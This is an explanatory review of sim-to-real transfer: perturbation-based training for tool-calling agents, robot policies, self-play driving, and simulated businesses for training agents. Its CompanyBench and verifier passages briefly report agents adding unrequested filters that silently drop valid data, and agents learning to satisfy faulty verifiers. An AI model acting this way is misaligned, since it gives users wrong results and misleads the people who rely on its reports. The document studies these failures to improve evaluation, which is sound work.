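AgentRobustBench contains 199 short tasks from five existing benchmarks and 22 types of perturbation. Four types change the wording of requests and descriptions, six add distractor tools, six add misleading prices or response times, and six make a tool fail. Zhou and colleagues linked each type to a reported software fault or a published study. For example, OpenAI's software for building agents could freeze when two servers offered tools with the same name.

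To test how the agent handles runtime errors, a program intercepts its first tool call and returns an error message, such as a timeout. The agent then gets a second turn, earning full credit if it makes the correct call and none if it gives up.

The researchers tested 21 models. Changes of wording lowered every model's accuracy by less than 5 points, and distractor tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20. Runtime errors reduced accuracy by about 30 points on average, and misleading prices and response times by about 40. Larger models scored higher without perturbations but were not reliably more robust. For example, both runtime errors and misleading labels lowered LoopTool-32B's accuracy more than that of its 8B version.

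ToolRL-DR applies domain randomization to this problem. Zhou and colleagues took ToolRL, an existing method for training tool-using models, and replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with perturbed ones. They drew these evenly from the first 16 types and left out runtime errors. The table shows clean accuracy in per cent and the points lost under each group of perturbations.

| Model | Clean | Wording | Distractors | Misleading labels | Runtime errors |
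|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before this training | 60.8 | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Clean training (ToolRL) | 63.8 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Perturbed training (ToolRL-DR) | 64.3 | 0.9 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 70.9 | 4.9 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 27.6 |

Runtime errors lowered performance by 31.5 points after clean training and by 23.1 points after perturbed training, although the agent had never seen such errors in training. Zhou and colleagues think the perturbed-trained agent learned to be more persistent. After an error, the clean-trained model made no second call in 380 of the 1,194 test cases, compared with about 240 for the perturbed-trained model. Some of the extra calls were wrong, so total failures fell by less, from 808 to 702.

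The first row of the table suggests that perturbed training only prevented the added fragility that clean training caused. Before either kind of training, runtime errors lowered the model's accuracy by 23.7 points, almost the same as after perturbed training. Accuracy after an error was 37.1% before training, 32.3% after clean training and 41.2% after perturbed training. Most of the 4.1-point gain from perturbed training matches the rise in clean accuracy.

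Transfer between the other types was also limited. Training on wording changes and distractors raised accuracy on misleading labels from 18.8% to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that included misleading labels raised it to 30.3%.

Perturbing every training example did no harm in ToolRL-DR, unlike in the NoisyAgent ablation. A version with half clean and half perturbed examples gave similar results, losing 23.2 points to runtime errors. The difference between ToolRL-DR and NoisyAgent probably comes from their tasks. ToolRL-DR changes the text of a single decision and always leaves the correct call available. NoisyAgent can disrupt a long conversation at several points, so constant noise leaves few successful attempts to learn from.

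### Whether to try again or report the error

If a tool returns "connection error", COVERT rewards an agent that reports the failure, while AgentRobustBench gives that agent 0 and rewards a second call. An agent trained on one rule could score badly under the other, even if it behaved sensibly.

The best response depends on the error and on what the call does. Repeating a search after a timeout is harmless, but repeating a refund could pay the customer twice, so the agent should first check whether the refund went through. AgentRobustBench gives full credit for repeating a call after an error message that the agent's credentials are invalid or expired, even though the same call would normally fail again in a real system.

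Persistence also helps less when a fault lasts. The clean-trained 3B model recovered from a single timeout in 47.7% of cases, but in only 14.6% when the timeout could recur up to three times. Training on a mix of temporary and permanent faults could teach an agent when to keep trying and when to report the fault, as long as the verifier accepts an honest report of a permanent fault.

### Small models and familiar noise

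The models in the three training studies have between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Larger models have the same weakness (GPT-5.2 lost 20 points to tool noise), but the same training may not help them, and some results on frontier models conflict with these findings. The best sign that the method can be used at a larger scale comes from Meituan, the Chinese delivery company where several of NoisyAgent's researchers work. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), the company trained its released model of that name with user and tool noise, which it increased as the model learned to handle it.

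Language models also wrote much of the noise, and their errors may be milder or more uniform than those people make. For example, AgentRobustBench based its typing errors on a reported fault in which a user misspelled a technical name and the agent copied the mistake into a tool call. But the instructions for generating these errors told the model not to alter names, numbers or technical terms. The small losses from wording changes may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of the most harmful typing errors. None of the three training sets deliberately varies the language of requests, although such variation also causes tool-calling errors.

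The similarity between training and test noise is a more serious limitation. NoisyAgent and AgentNoiseBench share several authors and almost the same list of noise types. NoisyAgent's training tasks also came from τ²-bench and VitaBench, the two benchmarks on which its tests are based. The models trained without noise used the same tasks, so the comparison between methods is still fair, but the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would perform in a new business with different faults. ToolRL-DR trained on 16 of the 22 noise types in its test, though on different tasks. Its result on runtime errors and COVERT's results with unfamiliar tools are better evidence of transfer, but both come from short tasks, and COVERT's gains did not extend to longer ones.

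## From simulation to physical robots

A tool call is text in both training and deployment, but a robot carries out a command with motors, gears and a battery, which a simulator only approximates. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the simulated and real environments the "reality gap". The sim-to-real gap, defined earlier, is the difference between a policy's scores in those two environments. Engineers cannot remove the reality gap completely, but a policy that tolerates what remains can still perform well on a real robot.

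### Where simulated and real robots differ

The table pairs five physical differences from Aljalbout and colleagues' survey with perturbations that partly cover them.

| Difference | Usual simplification | Perturbation that helps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | A few contact points, simple friction | Random friction, stiffness and object size | Bending and other effects the simulator has no variable for |
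| Motor lag | Full torque at once, in proportion to the command | Random delay, strength and play in the gears | Weakness that depends on heat, load or age |
| Sensor noise | Random errors of a fixed typical size | Noise on each step, plus a constant error for each run | Errors that depend on surfaces, light or motion |
| Communication delay | None | Random delays and lost messages | The emergency slowdown that a long loss can trigger |
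| Safety systems | None | Random limits on speed and force | Rules that act at a particular place or moment |

Randomization changes the numbers in a simulator's equations, not the equations themselves. Suppose a designer allows for a weak battery by drawing one motor strength between 85% and 100% for each run. A real battery's voltage drops under load, so the motors may have full strength while the robot walks and only 85% when it jumps. No training run includes such a drop. A policy with memory might even adapt to full-strength motors during its first gentle steps. An adversary that weakens the motors at the worst moment would cover this case, though it would probably also make the robot more cautious.

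Depth cameras tend to lose data at the edges of objects, where a gripper needs it. Simple random noise doesn't reproduce this pattern because it spreads errors evenly over the image.

Many real robot arms have virtual walls, which are software boundaries that stop the arm before it leaves a permitted area. A policy trained without these walls may keep pushing against them. The walls always act in the same place, so noise is a poor substitute for them, and engineers do better to copy them into the simulator, along with the robot's filters and control rates. This is not always possible, because many manufacturers restrict access to the software that drives the motors. Engineers then have to infer its behaviour from how the robot responds.

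### A cart and a pendulum

In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, Xu and Tran (2026) describe a case small enough to inspect in full. A motor drives a cart along a short track, and a pendulum hangs from the cart on a hinge. One policy must swing the pendulum up, and another must then balance it.

The balancing policy worked on the real cart without randomization in training, and it recovered from taps that tilted the pendulum by up to about 14 degrees. The first swing-up policy broke a plastic wheel in less than two seconds. It had learned to switch the motor violently, at one point from −6.5 to +9.1 volts within 0.02 seconds. The simulated wheels could not slip or break, so randomizing masses or motor constants would not have exposed the policy to this failure.

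Xu and Tran therefore put a filter between the policy and the motor. If x is the voltage the policy asks for and y is the voltage the motor receives, then on each step

new y = y + (h/τ)(x − y), with h = 0.01 seconds and τ = 0.3 seconds.

At each step, the motor's voltage moves one thirtieth of the way towards the requested value, so it changes by at most 0.67 volts even if the request jumps from −10 to +10 volts, compared with about 8 volts in the run that broke the wheel. This filter was active both in training and in the lab, so the policy learned to act with it in place.

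The researchers then trained swing-up policies with different amounts of randomization. They scored each policy in 100 simulated runs of 7 seconds and tried it on the real cart. The scores are sums of penalties, so values closer to 0 are better.

| Values randomized | Score, no noise | Score, heavy noise | Upright under heavy noise | Real cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three motor constants, ±5%, widened gradually | −1,371 | −1,747 | 100 of 100 | Worked |
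| Four constants, ±10%, widened gradually | −1,329 | −2,327 | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| Four constants, ±10% from the start | −915 | −912 | 0 of 100 | Failed |
| All constants, ±10%, widened gradually | −1,331 | −2,353 | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| None | −1,341 | −2,486 | 82 of 100 | Failed |

In simulation without noise, the only policy that worked on the real cart had the worst score of the five. A policy that never raised the pendulum had the best score. A policy loses 10 points for each step the pendulum hangs, or 7,000 over a full run, so this one probably ended its runs early, for example by driving off the track. Xu and Tran conclude that simulated reward is a poor guide to hardware performance. Reliability under heavy noise may be a better guide, since the policy that worked on the real cart was the only one in their table that raised the pendulum in every heavy-noise run.

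The study is weak evidence that narrow ranges are better in general, because the successful setting differed from the others in the number of constants, the width of the range and the length of the curriculum. The researchers also did not test it without the curriculum. Even the successful policy performed much worse on the real system than in simulation. In simulation it brought the pendulum close to upright in about 2 seconds, while the real system typically took 15 to 40 seconds to get it upright and stable.

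### Calibrating the simulator

The cart's balancing policy transferred easily because the researchers had an accurate model of their equipment. Engineers obtain such models through system identification, which means measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulator until it behaves the same way. A simple check is to replay recorded commands in the simulator and calculate the average squared distance between the simulated and recorded states.

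Different parameters can explain the same measurements. In an example from Aljalbout and colleagues, a robot pushes a block across a table, and the resistance could come from a heavy block or from high friction. At constant speed, a 1-kilogram block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a 2-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.2 both take 3.9 newtons to push. To tell them apart, the robot has to accelerate the block. Each metre per second squared of acceleration takes an extra 1 newton for the lighter block and 2 for the heavier one.

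Calibration data can also determine the range of parameters used in training, as in offline domain randomization. Simulation-based inference does this by estimating how probable each combination of parameters is, so in the block example the sampled values of mass and friction would stay linked. Sampling them from two independent ranges would also produce a 2-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.4, which resists twice as strongly as the real one, so training would include a case that the data rule out.

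Engineers can also build the simulated scene from recordings. Software reconstructs the shapes of objects from camera images, estimates how doors and drawers move, and renders new views with a network fitted to the real images. Moving parts are hard to identify if nobody moves them during the recording. Photographs also give little information about mass or friction, so engineers still have reason to randomize both.

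If a simulator's equations are themselves wrong, adjusting their parameters may not help. Engineers can instead train a network on real data to correct the simulator's predictions. In one example from the survey, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a network to add corrective forces to a simulation of a soft, air-driven arm.

Other methods correct the actions instead. Suppose a real motor delivers only 80% of the movement that the simulator predicts. The survey describes two ways to use this information:

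- Christiano and colleagues (2016) trained the policy in the uncorrected simulator and translated its commands afterwards. In this example, the translation would multiply every command by 1.25.
- Hanna and Stone (2017) put the correction into the simulator before training, where it would multiply every action by 0.8.

The choice matters when the motor reaches its limit. No translation can get more than full power out of a motor, so a policy trained in the uncorrected simulator may attempt a jump that the real robot cannot make, while one trained with the correction can learn to work within the real motor's limits. Either way, the correction is reliable only for movements similar to those in the recordings, and randomization can add a safety margin for other movements.

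### Teachers, students and adaptation

A simulator can supply information that no real robot has, such as the exact friction under each foot. Teacher-student training uses this information without making the final policy depend on it:

1. A teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning in randomized worlds, with access to the full state.
2. A student policy receives only what the robot's real sensors would provide, including noise and delay.
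3. The student learns to choose the same actions as the teacher.
4. Engineers install the student on the robot.

Pure imitation can make a student perform worse than it could when the teacher sees something the student cannot. In the earlier example, the ledge is wet on half of all days. The teacher can see the floor, so it takes the ledge on dry days and the safe route on wet ones, and averages (8 + 4)/2 = 6 points. A student that cannot see the floor and copies how often the teacher takes each route picks between the two routes at random with equal probability. It averages 4.6 points, but would average 5.2 if it always took the ledge.

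The student therefore also needs to learn from its own rewards. Radosavovic and colleagues (2024) trained a humanoid robot to walk this way, with a loss that combined imitation of the teacher with reinforcement learning. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, the balance between the two changed on a schedule during training.

If the student can work out what the floor is like, it can earn more than 5.2. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA) trains legged robots to do this. In simulation, one network compresses hidden facts about the ground and the robot into a short code, which the policy learns to use. The real robot has to estimate the code from its recent commands and the movements that followed. A foot that slides further than expected suggests slippery ground, so the robot can adjust its steps without seeing what it is walking on.

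This kind of adaptation depends on perturbation. If every training world had the same friction, the policy would not need to infer it from how its feet slide. Aljalbout and colleagues credit large-scale parallel simulation with very robust walking by four-legged robots on difficult terrain. More recently, policies trained in simulation have also controlled two-legged robots.

### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

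*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) remains a useful test of these ideas because it reports scores for the same policies in simulation and on the real robot. OpenAI trained a robot hand with 20 powered joints on simulated experience equivalent to about 13,000 years. The researchers randomized friction, gravity, object size, motor delay and play in the gears. They also added disturbances generated by random neural networks to imitate unmodelled effects.

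They first compared policies on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested orientation after another. A run ended when the hand reached 50 successes, dropped the block or took too long. The table gives the average number of successes per run, over 500 simulated and 10 real runs.

| Training ranges | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by the researchers | 42.5 | 2.7 |
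| Widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Widened automatically, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies did about equally well in simulation, but one did five times better than the other on the real hand. The simulated test used ranges like those the researchers had set by hand, which favoured the policy trained on them. A test that resembles the training worlds can therefore fail to show which policy will work better on a real robot.

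A policy that transfers successfully to a physical robot can also perform worse on it later. A policy from OpenAI's previous project had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. When the researchers ran the same policy again, it averaged 4.0, presumably because the hardware had changed.

For the cube, the researchers used a difficult scramble that required 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving it. It received each move as a separate goal, so the test measured dexterity, not the ability to solve the puzzle. With a cube whose built-in sensors reported the angles of its faces, the best policy completed all 43 moves in two of ten trials and at least 22 in six. When the hand relied on cameras alone, it reached 22 moves in two trials and never completed all 43. Most scrambles need fewer turns, so the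 hand would probably succeed more often on those.

The effect of randomization is clearest in the camera system, whose network was trained only on simulated images. When the colours, lighting and camera positions in those images were randomized, the network's estimates of the cube's orientation were off by an average of 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images. Without randomization, the error was 4.0 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on real images.

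The policy also adapted during a run. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took longest, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than the first. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, the next flip slowed down again. A small network trained on the memory could predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy after a few seconds. On the real hand, the policy still made some moves when the hand wore a rubber glove, when fingers were tied together, or when someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe, but the researchers didn't measure how often it succeeded.

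These results favour wide ranges, while the cart-pole results favoured narrow ones. Two differences between the projects may explain this. OpenAI did not seriously try to calibrate its model of the cube, so a narrow range would probably have missed the real cube's properties. Its policy also had memory, which it could use to infer the cube's properties. The cart's policy received only the current position, angle and velocities, so it needed a single way of acting that suited every cart in the range.

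### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

Walking robots also depend on contact, but they usually have more room for error than a robot inserting a plug into a socket, which fails if the plug is a few millimetres out of place. A foot that lands a centimetre off target can still support the robot, and the next step can correct a small slip.

Gripping has a sharp threshold as well. A half-kilogram object weighs 4.9 newtons. If two fingers press on it from opposite sides and the friction coefficient is 0.5, each must press with at least 4.9 newtons to hold it. If the real coefficient is 0.4, each needs 6.1 newtons, so a policy that learned the exact minimum in simulation drops the object. Randomizing friction teaches the policy to press harder, which works for a metal bracket but could crush a strawberry. To handle both, the robot has to sense slipping and adjust its grip.

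A robot can often walk using only sensors in its own body, but to handle an object it also has to track the object as it moves, and its fingers may block the camera's view. Depth measurements transfer better than colour images, which are hard to render realistically. Even so, errors accumulate, because a small error in the estimated position changes which surfaces touch.

Aljalbout and colleagues write that simplified contact models are particularly harmful in contact-rich manipulation, though they do not compare success rates between walking and manipulation. Drone racing fits the same explanation, since it involves no contact unless a drone crashes, and policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions at it.

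Designers can make manipulation easier to transfer by slowing the robot down, since errors in mass and motor lag matter less at low speed. Fast low-level controllers also help because they correct small disturbances before the policy's next decision. Designers can also add real data. Maddukuri and colleagues trained camera-guided manipulation policies on simulated and real examples together, and Niu and colleagues gave less weight to simulated steps that differed greatly from real ones. Both approaches helped, according to the survey.

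Recent commercial results rely on such mixtures. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (Infobae, 2026) reports that in tests at two Mercedes-Benz factories, a humanoid robot moved metal brackets from bins to trays in the right order, with a success rate of 96%. The robot's manufacturer, Apptronik, said the models improved greatly during a few weeks of extra training and then lost very little performance when moved to the factory.

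This is good evidence that a trained humanoid can do useful work outside the laboratory, but weak evidence about simulation. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that the training combined real demonstrations with thousands of simulated trials, which another AI model generated from a filmed scene. It also mentions a data set with 5,000 hours of manipulation for training the sense of touch. The article does not give the share of training that took place in simulation, or a score without the simulated trials. Apptronik's statement also seems to compare performance before and after the move to the factory, rather than performance in simulation and in reality.

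The model also runs on remote servers, which adds delay, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. A DeepMind director says in the same report that removing the remaining 4% of failures will be difficult.

### Driving policies trained by self-play

A self-driving car touches little except the road, so it avoids most of the problems of manipulation, and its main difficulty is other drivers. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without any recordings of human driving. Up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians share a map in their simulator, GIGAFLOW. One policy controls them all, so it learns through self-play, by interacting with copies of itself.

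Several perturbations kept the copies from all behaving alike:

- The program stretched, skewed and mirrored the eight maps at random.
- It added noise to each vehicle's knowledge of its own state and to its movements.
- It varied each vehicle's size and handling.
- It gave each vehicle different reward weights, so that some drove cautiously and others tended to run red lights. No vehicle could observe another's goals or weights.

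Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took less than ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. The policy beat the best specialized systems on three driving benchmarks, although it had not been trained on any of them. In one benchmark, based on recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of these, since the others began with a collision or were caused by vehicles that the benchmark controlled.

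In a separate test, the policy drove an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents. This is weak evidence of how it would perform on real roads, because the researchers reduced the noise and set every vehicle to give priority to safety, so the policy drove among careful copies of itself. All the work took place in simulation, and the policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly instead of working them out from camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that claims about the physical world must wait for methods that transfer the policy to real vehicles.

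An attempt to build a system like GIGAFLOW shows how much such a transfer might require. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on a real car. On one set of routes in CARLA, a more detailed simulator, the policies had driving scores of 30 and 29, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. Their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on much less simulated experience, so the lower scores do not refute GIGAFLOW's results.

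CARLA served as a partial stand-in for reality in work by Sisask and colleagues. In training, they multiplied each vehicle's steering and acceleration commands by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Policies trained without this perturbation made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. One of the two policies had no memory, so it probably handled the hidden factors by constantly correcting its course, without identifying them.

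Other problems arose because the policy trained only with copies of itself. The researchers set up 63 encounters in which one car on a main road and another on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, even though the other car had a yield line. This habit can be safe between two copies, but a human driver would not expect it. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads.

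A little human data can help, at least when there are few training worlds. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) measured how often policies caused collisions in simulated traffic. After self-play on 100 maps, the rate was 28.9%. Adding 30 minutes of human driving lowered it to 16.8%, while adding 3 hours lowered it only to 21.8%. More varied maps made a larger difference. Self-play on 10,000 maps without human data lowered the rate to 3.2%.

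Perception is the other missing part. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that take simulated camera views as input, using a simulator that gives up some realism for speed. Sisask and colleagues' policies still receive the exact positions of nearby vehicles, including any that a wall would hide from a real car. The researchers intend to add hidden vehicles and detection errors to the training before using the policies in Tartu.

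## From simulated workplaces to real businesses

Customers and colleagues are often the main difficulty for an agent that works in an office, as other drivers are for a self-driving car. Several companies now sell simulated workplaces where agents can practise dealing with them. One builder of these simulations has shown that such practice can improve scores in other simulations, but there is much less evidence from real businesses.

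### Invented companies

Turing, which sells training environments to AI developers, created a fictional pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep and gave its employees salaries, duties and personal lives. The Atlantic described the company in a report on fictional businesses used to train AI. According to a summary by the radio station WOWO, these simulated firms have financial records, performance reviews, internal emails, disputes and gossip. Former lawyers, investment bankers and management consultants recreate the professional work. One exercise is a wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 fictional documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate.

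The irrelevant documents have a use. An agent that received only the five papers it needed would never practise finding them.

Turing's *Building Production-Ready RL Gyms for Commercial Agent Workflows Across 4 Platforms* describes a simulated sales department. The client wanted copies of real sales tools in which agents could assess potential customers, contact them and schedule meetings without using live systems. Automatic checks would score partial as well as complete success.

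*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of Corecraft, a fictional online seller of computer parts created by the researchers' employer, Surge AI. The simulated company has more than 2,500 linked records, which the agent can search and change using 23 tools. A single customer's question may involve an order, a compatibility rule, a warranty and a current promotion. Experts wrote each task and its rubric, a list of criteria that the answer must meet. For example, the agent might have to point out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card.

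Corecraft also contains deliberate noise, such as conflicting timestamps and incomplete records. Its search tool returns at most 10 results and doesn't indicate when there are more. When a task required finding all of a product's November orders, GPT-5.2 received exactly 10, going back only to November 18, and treated them as the full list. A person who had used office software for years would probably have suspected that some orders were missing.

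Builders expect this training to carry over to real businesses because they assume that the simulated firm resembles a real one, its simulated users behave like customers, and its verifier rewards what a business would want. There is some evidence on each assumption.

### How closely the firm resembles a real one

Salesforce, which sells business software and agents, reports that in its own evaluation 90% of domain experts rated its synthetic business data as realistic or better. This rating measures how the data look. A synthetic customer database could look convincing but lack the problems that make real ones hard to use.

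Turing also built a test, *CompanyBench* (Ma, Waters and colleagues, 2026), from five years of a real financial technology firm's data. The team removed personal information and turned past work assignments into tasks. The data include 148 million database rows and millions of Slack messages and tickets, far more material than an agent faces in Corecraft. On 64 hard tasks with ten attempts each, GPT-5.5 passed every required check 44.4% of the time in August 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 35.9% of the time.

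The failures suggest what a simulated firm should contain. Agents guessed which database tables to use instead of reading the firm's documentation. When they couldn't find a figure at once, they sometimes spent the rest of their effort looking for an authoritative document that didn't exist. They added plausible filters nobody had asked for, which silently removed valid rows. They also worked out the right number but never posted it to Slack or filed the required ticket.

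A designer could reproduce all four situations in an invented company. But CompanyBench is itself reconstructed from old records, and Ma and colleagues don't report training an agent in an invented company and then testing it on these tasks. The scores show that real records are difficult, but not whether practice on fictional ones would help.

Simulated firms may also not need to resemble the real one exactly. As in domain randomization, a varied collection of invented firms might be enough if the real firm falls within their range. By that argument, training in Cirrus Sleep alone is like training a robot at one value of friction, however carefully Turing has written the employees' emails. Turing advertises more than 300 environments, but that number is little evidence of how much they differ in the respects that matter. An agent trained in 300 firms where every important document is up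 to date would still be unprepared for one where the official price list is two years old.

More realistic simulations can also teach agents unwanted habits. Employees at Cirrus Sleep often burn out and rarely take time off, according to WOWO, and The Atlantic's report raises the concern that AI systems could absorb such norms. That would depend partly on the rubric. A rubric that checks only whether every shift is filled would not penalize an agent for overworking employees.

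### Simulated customers and real people

The assumption about users is the easiest one to test, because researchers can keep the agent, tools and tasks the same and replace the language model that plays the customer with a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) did this with 451 people and 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose language models as customers, and its success rate reached 77.8% with the easiest one, a sim-to-real gap of 14.2 percentage points.

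The simulators wrote differently from people, as the figures for GPT-4o illustrate.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers often open with a full name, email address, order number and date, while real customers are more likely to write that they need help with a return and wait for a question. An agent that trains only with customers who give everything at the start gets little practice asking for missing details. This fits SynthAgent's earlier result, where most of the gain in the airline tasks seems to have come from withholding information at the start.

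More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specially for user simulation or human-like behaviour than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, so a simulator can be harder to serve than a real customer without being more realistic.

They also tried to correct the problem by telling GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. In a trial with 50 tasks, some behaviours became more like those of people, but an overall index of similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Comparing one group of people with another gave an index of 92.7. Adding impatience or vagueness to a user simulator, as NoisyAgent does, may therefore make the agent more robust, but it won't necessarily make the simulated customer more human.

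The comparison was also limited by its human participants, who were paid to play a role from written instructions and had no money or travel plans at stake. Real customers might be angrier or know their own bookings better.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an average success rate can hide much of the error in simulated results. The researchers chose 18 retail tasks according to how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. Three tasks had no successes, three had one, and so on up to five, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%, less than 5 points lower. But within the six groups of tasks, the simulated and human rates differed by about 15 points on average.

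The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and in only 39.0% on tasks it had solved in three of the five. Chance could explain some of the gap between results with the simulator and results with people, since five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty. But if every success rate were equally likely beforehand, a task with five failures would have an expected success rate of about 14%. This is well below 30.8%, so chance probably explains only part of the gap on the hardest tasks.

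The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed the simulator between two tests could mistake the difference for progress in the agent.

The agent also served some people worse than others. It succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, but the second group had only 22 people. Differences between young participants in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller and could have arisen by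 chance. Testing the agent with a single simulated customer who writes in one style would not reveal any of these differences.

### Requests in other languages

A change of language is a clearer example of an observation gap, because only the text of the request changes while the tools and the correct action stay the same. The table gives error rates in per cent for three of the five models in a study of multilingual tool calling reported by Liu and colleagues.

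| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |

GPT-5's error rate was more than twice as high in Chinese as in English. The agents often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but then copied a value in the customer's language into a field that accepts only English. For example, an agent might search for flights to 北京 when the booking system recognizes only "Beijing", and the system would reject the search or find no flights.

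Testing only in English would also have given a misleading ranking of the models. GPT-5 made more errors in English than three of the other four models, but it made the fewest in Chinese.

Developers can address this gap more directly than most gaps by translating training requests while keeping the correct call fixed, in the way COVERT rewords a request without changing the answer. They could also have a program convert values before they reach the tool. The figures come from benchmark tasks, so they measure the effect of changing the language. A business would still have to find out how often its own customers' requests cause such errors.

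### What the verifier rewards

τ-bench gives a reward of 1 if the final database matches the expected one and the agent has provided the required information, and 0 otherwise. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successes. They judged 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes.

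Some of this disagreement may come from known mistakes in τ-bench's tasks, and some from customers and firms wanting different things. A customer may be delighted with a refund that the rules forbid, but the verifier should still score that conversation 0. Another customer may accept a replacement that the firm would also be happy to send, yet the agent scores 0 because the answer key lists a refund. So neither the participants' ratings nor the verifier's scores perfectly measure what the business wants. A firm would also care whether the customer came back, which can't be measured in a simulated world that resets after every conversation.

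Asking a language model to rate the service doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, but it rated the whole conversation higher than people did, by 18% of the scale.

Corecraft's rubrics are more detailed. During training, the reward was the share of criteria that the agent's final response met, as judged by a language model. This gives the agent credit for partial progress, but it makes the reward depend heavily on the written response. A business would also want to check the action itself, because an agent can find the right figure and never file the ticket, as some did in CompanyBench. Faulty verifiers can do more harm in training than in testing, because the agent learns to satisfy them.

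### Training in Corecraft

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training in an invented company is useful. They trained GLM 4.6, an open language model with 357 billion parameters, for one pass through 1,000 Corecraft tasks, with 16 attempts at each. They then tested it on 150 other Corecraft tasks and on benchmarks it had not trained on.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
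| New Corecraft tasks, all criteria met | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL, several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL, simple calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Toolathlon is the most informative of these because its 108 tasks are so unlike customer service. They include grading coursework and managing servers, with 604 tools in 32 applications. Training raised the number of tasks that the model solved in all three runs from 10 to 19, so the model also became more consistent. Its average number of steps per task rose from 28 to 33.

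This seems to conflict with NVIDIA's experience with Nemotron 3 Super, where training on a single environment severely lowered scores on other benchmarks. Corecraft's training was short, and all the outside tests involved tools, so there may have been less opportunity for scores to fall. Tests of mathematics or general conversation might have given a different result.

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues attribute the gains to Corecraft's realism, variety and expert rubrics. But they didn't train the same model in a cruder environment for comparison, so any decent set of tool-using tasks might have produced much of the improvement. The company that sells the environment also conducted the study. Most importantly, every test in the table is another constructed benchmark, so the result shows transfer from one simulation to others but not to a real business.

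### A simulated vending machine and real shops

Andon Labs, a company in San Francisco, tests agents in simulated and real businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra led the published ranking with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

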